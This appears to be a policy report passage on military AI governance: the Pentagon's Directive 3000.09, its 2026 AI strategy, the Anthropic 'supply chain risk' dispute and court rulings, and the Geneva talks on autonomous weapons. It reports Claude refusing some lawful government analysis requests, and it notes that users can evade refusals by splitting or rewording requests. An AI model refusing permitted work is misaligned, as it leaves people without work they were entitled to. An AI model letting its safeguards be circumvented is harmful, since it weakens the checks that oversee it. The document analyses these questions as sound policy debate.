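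The best argument for fielding an agent could be that it makes fewer errors than people do. Testers would need about 2,300 trials of the agent and another 2,300 of people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. The agent and the people must also work from the same information. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment would not meet that condition, because the company with the best score had prepared the data for its software.

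An average can also hide how errors are distributed. Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human officers make different mistakes and one may notice another's. An agent that is better than people on average might still fire on every soldier who surrenders in an unfamiliar way, so testers would have to compare the worst cases separately.

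## Who sets the limits in the United States?

For now, the Pentagon largely sets its own limits. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and human judgement but doesn't ban any weapon. Anthropic tried to keep two limits through its contract, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company's products from military work. Congress has drafted limits on military AI, but they were still under negotiation in early December 2026. Most of the evidence here consists of orders, contracts and court rulings, which show more about what officials must do or want to do than about what happens in practice.

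### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

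A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, if a drone was sent to strike a fuel truck near a bridge and the truck failed to appear, the drone could not carry on into the next town without further input from an operator.

Testing has to be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

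Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The reviewers check, among other things, that lawyers have examined the weapon and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change beyond what was approved, the weapon needs a new review.

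Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group. The others are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for language-model agents. If an operator selects the target, the weapon doesn't need senior review, even when an agent found the target, ranked it first and wrote the summary the operator read. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some of these agents under the directive, but officials would have to decide how much influence over a target list makes software part of a weapon.

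### It doesn't ban autonomous weapons

The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that pick their own targets, so it neither bans autonomous weapons nor always requires a person in the loop. Many people believe otherwise, and Pentagon officials have encouraged the belief that a person is always required. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one of them cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

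Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive when the department reissued it in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive also doesn't specify what level of judgement is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target before launch has exercised some judgement. That may be enough for a ship defending itself against 20 missiles, when nobody could approve each shot. It would be much harder to justify for a drone looking for fighters in a town.

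The directive has other gaps. Senior review starts at formal development, so a company or laboratory can build and demonstrate an autonomous weapon before any reviewer sees it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although the requirements for testing and human judgement would remain. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

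Outsiders also can't tell how demanding the review is or whether it has rejected any weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### The missing revision

No revised version of the directive was public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). After the revision, the Pentagon must review the directive every year.

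The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for faster adoption and respect for the chain of command, but doesn't mention keeping a person in the loop. The memorandum replaced a 2024 order by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

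The targeting doctrine that the military approved in April points towards more autonomy. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, it says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the Defense Department would move too fast and wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what it was considering. Both could be right, because officers generally don't want weapons that fail but may discover the failures too late if they rush.

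### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth had already made speed the priority. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set out seven projects in its AI strategy of 9 January to show how fast the rest of the military should move. Agent Network is meant to provide agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

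The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend. The published text doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement over force, but the strategy also has classified annexes.

Two of the strategy's instructions could weaken existing safeguards. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and the strategy doesn't specify whether the board could bypass that procedure.

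The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The 3,000 trials of 20 minutes needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take at least five test ranges, each running eight hours a day for all 30 days. Testers would then have to start again with the next model. The deadline causes little trouble for software that drafts emails, but for an agent that directs drones, the department would have to choose between deploying a new model before its tests are complete and using an older one.

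A small survey gives some evidence of how development teams treat existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were meant to identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but the officials had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own projects.

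The strategy also directed the Pentagon to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. That instruction escalated a disagreement with Anthropic.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In July the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

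Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to court records summarised in PJ Media's opinion article *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation increased the department's doubts that Claude would perform when needed.

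The final break took less than two weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of these dates from the appeal court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" |
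| 4 March | Anthropic received the notice by email |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most |

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but staff reportedly used Claude in the campaign against Iran that followed.

Both sides can cite that continued use in their favor. It is odd that the military relied on Claude in a war if Claude was too risky to keep. But if the military could not stop using Claude even when the president ordered it to, one company had become very hard to replace, which is a risk whatever its intentions.

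The 180 days ended on 2 September. In late September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the removal as ongoing. The Pentagon has not published how much of Claude's military work has moved to other models.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differ.

| Law | Whom it covers | Court | Result |
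|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4713 of Title 41 | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Section 3252 of Title 10 | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Federal district court in San Francisco | Found the designation unlawful in August |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She saw no sound basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

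The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing authorised work. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the exclusion followed from the contract dispute, not the company's opinions.

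Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading is broad, because nearly every software company controls how its product works and many write limits on use into their licences.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive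 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

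### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

As Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made an agreement for classified work and published extracts from it. OpenAI agreed that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little. If the department loosens that policy, the clause may prohibit even less.

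OpenAI's stronger protection was technical. The company said its models would run in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on devices such as drones. That would keep the models out of any weapon that has to work without a radio link. This protection doesn't restrict OpenAI's open models, such as the one in the drone-contest bids.

Google reportedly accepted any lawful government purpose for its classified work, and xAI reportedly accepted the department's wording unchanged. Annett and Giordano describe plans to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. None of the three companies has published its whole contract, so this comparison relies on extracts and press reports. On that evidence, the main difference is who can change the limit. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the government changed its own rules, while the limit in OpenAI's published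 clause depends on those rules.

### Who should decide?

The department's first argument is that people accountable to voters should make military policy. Voters choose the president and Congress, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A company that sells artillery shells doesn't approve the targets, and in the department's view a software company that forbids a lawful use is making military policy. Another company might forbid different uses, so the rules for a mission would depend on which model the staff happened to be using.

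Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. A model that refuses a lawful request during an attack could lead to deaths, and the staff may have no time to rephrase the request or switch to another model. The company could also change the model in an update that no officer can inspect. NSPM-11 addresses this worry with a general policy that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends.

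Anthropic's first argument about weapons is that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. Published tests support this, such as the one in which Claude marked the Minab school as a possible target. A manufacturer often knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and if it sells the product for a use it considers unsafe, it shares the blame for any resulting harm.

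The company also argues that the law hasn't kept pace with AI. A promise to stay within the law is a weak limit where the law has few rules, and no federal statute requires a person to approve each attack. The problem is clearer in surveillance. An agency may lawfully obtain many scattered records about Americans, and a model can combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, a use few legislators had in mind when they wrote the rules.

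These arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. Elected officials can have the final say over weapons and still be wrong about whether a model is ready. Anthropic can refuse to sell its model for one use without claiming a right to stop the military from buying elsewhere. If the Pentagon had ended the contract and bought another company's model, officials would have kept their authority over weapons and Anthropic would have kept its right to refuse a sale.

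The supply-chain label goes further because it also restricts contractors. The department can reasonably defend this when Claude is part of software that runs a mission, since it could fail there just as it could in a system the department bought directly. That defense is much less convincing when a contractor uses Claude to proofread a manual.

It is also unclear whether the limit on weapons was blocking anything. In June, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, the dispute over weapons was about future uses, which the April doctrine suggests the military does not want to rule out.

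### What can a contract clause enforce on a classified network?

A clause is hard to enforce on a classified network because the supplier usually can't see a breach. Staff type their requests on computers that the company can't reach, and the answers stay there. In Maven, Claude also ran inside Palantir's software, which put another company between Anthropic and the user. Anthropic might learn of a breach only from an official, a contractor or a newspaper.

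The company could then complain, sue or end the contract, but the harm would already be done. Suing would be difficult if the evidence were secret. The government can end contracts too, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to do so with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for operational needs, so they could keep a model they depend on while looking for another.

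Limits built into a model apply wherever it runs, including on networks the company can't see, but they are crude. A model trained to refuse violent requests may refuse to help an analyst who is lawfully studying an intercepted threat, as Claude apparently did. Users can often get around a refusal by splitting up or rewording the request. The model also can't detect whether a person will review the target list it has just written.

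A supplier has more control if it hosts the model itself. If the model runs only in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can at least keep it from being installed on a drone. But hosting also lets the supplier switch the model off, which is a power NSPM-11 is meant to remove.

What a clause covers also depends on how its terms are defined. The term "fully autonomous" wouldn't cover a system that ranks 1,000 targets for officers to approve, even if they look at each one only briefly. So even if perfectly enforced, Anthropic's two limits would have allowed the reported uses of Claude in Iran.

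A better clause would rely on inspectors with security clearances. Software could record each request in a log that operators can't alter, and the inspectors could check a sample for prohibited uses and report the number of breaches to Congress without revealing the missions. This would leave lawful decisions with the government and give the clause some force, but the Pentagon would have to agree to the inspections.

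### The White House accord and Congress

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't appear to settle any of this. The commitments Reuters described in December cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for the companies' own controls. None of them restricts what a military agent may do, though an auditor might find a fault in a model that the military also uses.

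Congress has so far legislated mainly to get information. Earlier defence laws require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators may therefore learn of a revision before the public does.

The Senate's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy, would go further. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects, or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The military could use AI to plan attacks only with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill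 would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

The bill repeats the directive's phrase without explaining what level of judgement is appropriate. Putting the phrase in a statute would still matter, because the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it and a defence secretary couldn't rewrite it. The bill would also apply the phrase to planning attacks with AI, which could cover decision-support agents that the directive leaves out. Horowitz thinks Congress "could make a difference" with a law that makes people central to decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months. That is a reason to write the principle into law and leave the technical details to rules that officials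 can change.

The House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's the same month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. By late November, negotiators were working on a combined text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. It was not yet clear which of the Senate's AI provisions would survive.

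The same bill could also expand the use of autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate draft would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget, much like the Autonomous Warfare Command Hegseth wants. Support for the new command looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can create the command without a new law, but the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need one.

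Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith and Jack Reed will lead the two armed services committees. The committees will then be able to hold hearings, demand the revised directive and attach conditions to funding. A new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. War on the Rocks notes that the administration has already refused to follow some instructions in last year's defence act.

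## What rules are states negotiating?

States are working in Geneva on an international instrument about lethal autonomous weapons, but they haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write it. The existing laws of war apply to an attack by an agent just as they do to one by a pilot. This section relies on legal texts, votes and diplomats' statements, which show what governments officially accept rather than what their forces do.

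### What the law already requires

Suppose a commander orders an agent that controls four armed drones to "stop fuel reaching the brigade north of the river before dawn." The order names no target, so the agent could attack army tankers, a depot, a civilian petrol station or a bridge over the river.

Under the rule of distinction, the agent may attack only military targets, such as army tankers. A civilian tanker becomes a military target if the army hires it to carry fuel, and stops being one when it goes back to supplying a hospital. Camera footage can't show who hired a tanker, so the commander has to find out before launch whether the agent can tell these cases apart and, if it can't, restrict it to targets it can recognise.

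Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, and both can change overnight. If the drones burn the depot at midnight, destroying one more tanker at three in the morning may bring much less military advantage, and it could harm more civilians if the driver has parked under a block of flats. A commander who assessed the attack at ten in the evening was assessing a different situation, so they must be able to reconsider, or set limits tight enough for the first judgement to hold all night.

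Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets, choosing the weapon and timing that spare civilians most, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Here the commander has to decide in advance what a drone does if it finds a truck it can't identify while the radio link is down. The safe choice is to leave the truck alone, but the objective favors attacking it, because every tanker that gets through counts as a failure.

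Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review a new weapon before they adopt it, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers do this review, but the commander still needs to know what it covered. If the lawyers examined drones attacking ships at sea, their approval means little for attacks on tanker trucks on a town road.

If a drone hits the hospital's tanker unlawfully, the state that launched it is responsible and can't blame the software. In its December 2025 draft, the expert group GGE on LAWS wrote that the laws of war put obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". Punishing an individual is harder because war crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, and a commander who honestly expected the agent to hit army tankers may have had neither. In a March story carried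 by ThePrint, Reuters reported that some states want new rules to close such gaps in accountability, while others, including Russia and the United States, think existing law is enough.

### A convention that works by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons consists of a short main treaty and separate protocols, each on a type of weapon. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol, and states would choose whether to join it.

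The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision by formally objecting, even if the other 127 support it. In a joint statement before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress.

Consensus also keeps the countries that build these weapons in the negotiations. Singapore's delegate argued in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Most of the world joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which states negotiated outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

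### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report, which is not a treaty, lists elements that an instrument could contain but leaves open what kind of instrument that would be.

Drafters organised the elements in two tiers, one prohibiting some weapons and the other regulating the rest. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. It also prohibited attacks on civilians and any use whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Delegations disagree about how much of this tier the adopted report kept. France said the report confirms the two-tier approach, while Brazil complained that it dilutes the prohibitions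 and fails to recognise the one on weapons with unpredictable effects.

On human judgement and control, the December draft was more practical. States would:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention
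- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

With the fuel order, a limit on attacks would stop the agent from striking all night. Self-deactivation would shut down a drone that has lost its radio link, if its designers make that loss a trigger.

The adopted report requires "control and human judgement" to comply with the law and includes some measures to put them into practice. The December draft had "human judgement and control". Because "human" now describes only the judgement, a government might argue that software can supply the control. France, however, understood the report to confirm that people exercise control, and Italy said they may do so directly or indirectly.

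States have not agreed that the report has any force, even as an interpretation of existing law. Shortly before its adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

The Red Cross proposed two further rules in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC illustrates the risk of attacking other objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for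 a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Under this limit, the agent with the fuel order could attack army tankers but not hired tankers or the petrol station. An earlier draft included the limit, but the July 2026 draft did not, and delegates' accounts of the final report do not indicate that the group restored it.

### What disappeared in the last two days

On the morning of 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft and told delegates they had a day and a half left. He had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

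More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version:

- drops references to design and development
- removes ethical considerations
- removes predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- covers only the laws of war instead of all international law, so that human rights law, which matters most for police use, falls outside it

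The draft still mentioned reliability on 3 September, when Armenia welcomed the reference, so the group must have cut it in the final day and a half. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not consider such terms agreed or consistently understood in the laws of war. That is a fair objection to the drafting, but these properties are also the ones most in doubt when a language model chooses the target. Without traceability, for instance, an investigator may be unable to tell why an agent picked one tanker over another.

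The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters also seems to have been removed, since France later listed it among the missing elements. France and the United States both said reviews of modified systems needed more work. These may be the most important omissions for an agent that reorders its sub-goals and learns from memory.

Public accounts don't show which country was responsible for each cut. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes but didn't name the delegations. The United States praised the result, especially the paragraphs on control and human judgement.

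### The vote in New York

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The other 25 of the UN's 193 members must have abstained or not voted.

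Support had grown slightly by 2025, when a resolution received 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution called only for the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation".

General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and not all of the 163 committed themselves to a treaty. According to the Red Cross, the call was to negotiate "an instrument", which could be a political document. Fewer countries, around 100 in November, supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters.

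### The compromise in Geneva

The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not win consensus. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules, diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom, and negotiators argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

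States agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The instrument will cover how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Because the group works by consensus, any party that opposes a protocol now can still block one in 2028.

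The result is closer to what the United States asked for in September than to the seven countries' proposal. The American delegate wanted a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies, with more meeting time and possibly expert subgroups. But the experts now have to produce an instrument by a deadline, which goes beyond another round of general discussion.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said the path to one was "still open", Anews reported. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had stopped states from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing convention.

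The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and said the dangers had grown during 2026. Stop Killer Robots argued that the delay puts civilians at risk and criticised the exclusion of campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

### Why some states resist binding rules

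Russia gave its reasons in September. It says the laws of war fully apply to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Outsiders would then have no common standard for judging whether a state had kept control.

The United States argued that it is too early for detailed binding rules, because experts still disagree about how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and because the technology is changing quickly. It proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice in the meantime, which could help if they disclose enough. India worries that new rules could impede legitimate research and stigmatise the technology. Israel also opposed binding rules, but the coverage does not give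 its reasons.

Austria answered that another mandate for discussion would not solve the problems left over from the last one. Brazil's ambassador complained after the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Both complaints are reasonable after more than ten years of talks, but a quick treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the forces that have tested the most agents.

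Supporters of negotiations could take the issue elsewhere. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties have a conference called on a new protocol. By September, 70 parties, already a majority, supported negotiations. But parties would expect to adopt any protocol by consensus, so agreeing on a result would be harder than getting a conference called. States could also start negotiations by majority vote in the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots has suggested as another forum. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions.

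### Would the rules cover a language-model agent?

The group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on whether it uses a language model. Four versions of the fuel mission illustrate its limits.

The characterisation clearly covers an onboard model that searches for tankers and attacks the ones it selects, because the commander has set only a category of target.

Several states see a loophole in the exception for weapons that attack only targets people have picked. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, Ireland's delegate pointed out that the longer and farther a weapon travels, the less reliable its operator's assessment becomes. For example, if an officer picks a convoy of six army tankers and the drones arrive two hours later, a bus may have joined it. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each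 target in the group. Later, In den Bosch stated for the record that people must determine the group themselves, but that doesn't settle how long their decision stays valid.

An agent that just builds a list of tankers comes under the rules only if the list goes straight to the drones, because the agent and drones then count as one integrated system. If an officer approves each tanker first, the system is probably outside the characterisation, even if approval takes only 20 seconds.

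The words "is capable of" complicate this. If the approval step is a setting that an administrator can switch off, the combination is capable of attacking without approval. On the chair's reading, it would then arguably fall within the characterisation even while officers approve every strike. A government would probably reply that the system as configured lacks that capability, and the dispute could depend on one line of code or on who holds a password.

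The rules under negotiation would not cover an agent that redirects cameras or a model that translates orders when either works alone, although both can influence which truck the drones hit. The rules could cover either tool as a component of an integrated weapon, but a commander who used it with crewed aircraft would need to follow only the existing laws of war.

Sari offers a better starting point. He argues that people still help identify and select targets even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, so the definition should depend more on how operator and system divide the work. Reviewers of the list-building agent would then ask which trucks it discarded, what evidence the officer saw and who could change the criteria. This approach would address much of Davidovic's concern about judgement exercised too early or too late, but it would be harder to write into a treaty than a test of what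 a weapon can do.

### The summits and the political declaration

Two other efforts, neither of them binding, cover the agents that the Geneva talks leave out. One is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international summits that began in The Hague in 2023 and covers military AI in general, including intelligence and planning software. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

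In September 2025, a commission of experts advising REAIM recommended that military AI comply with international law, that people remain responsible for it from design to use, and that AI be barred from authorising nuclear strikes. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares making such recommendations now to "screaming into the void", because the United States has committed to dominating autonomous weapons.

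The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024. They pledged to give systems well-defined uses, test them throughout their lives, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate those that behave unexpectedly. They also pledged that senior officials would oversee the applications with the most serious consequences, whether or not they are weapons. An agent that produces target lists would therefore be covered even if it never controlled a drone. But the declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and a government can stop following it without breaking a treaty.

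| | Agent that only builds a target list | Onboard model that selects and attacks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laws of war | Apply to the attack that uses the list | Apply | Yes |
| Geneva elements of September 2026 | Outside, unless part of an integrated weapon | Covered | No |
| REAIM summits | Covered | Covered | No |
| Political declaration | Covered | Covered | No |

SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. For language-model agents, the most detailed rules would then apply only once software and weapon form one system, while voluntary principles would cover the earlier choices. Diplomats could narrow this gap without redefining autonomous weapons, for instance by requiring states to keep a record of what decision-support software recommended and discarded before any attack that relied on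 it.
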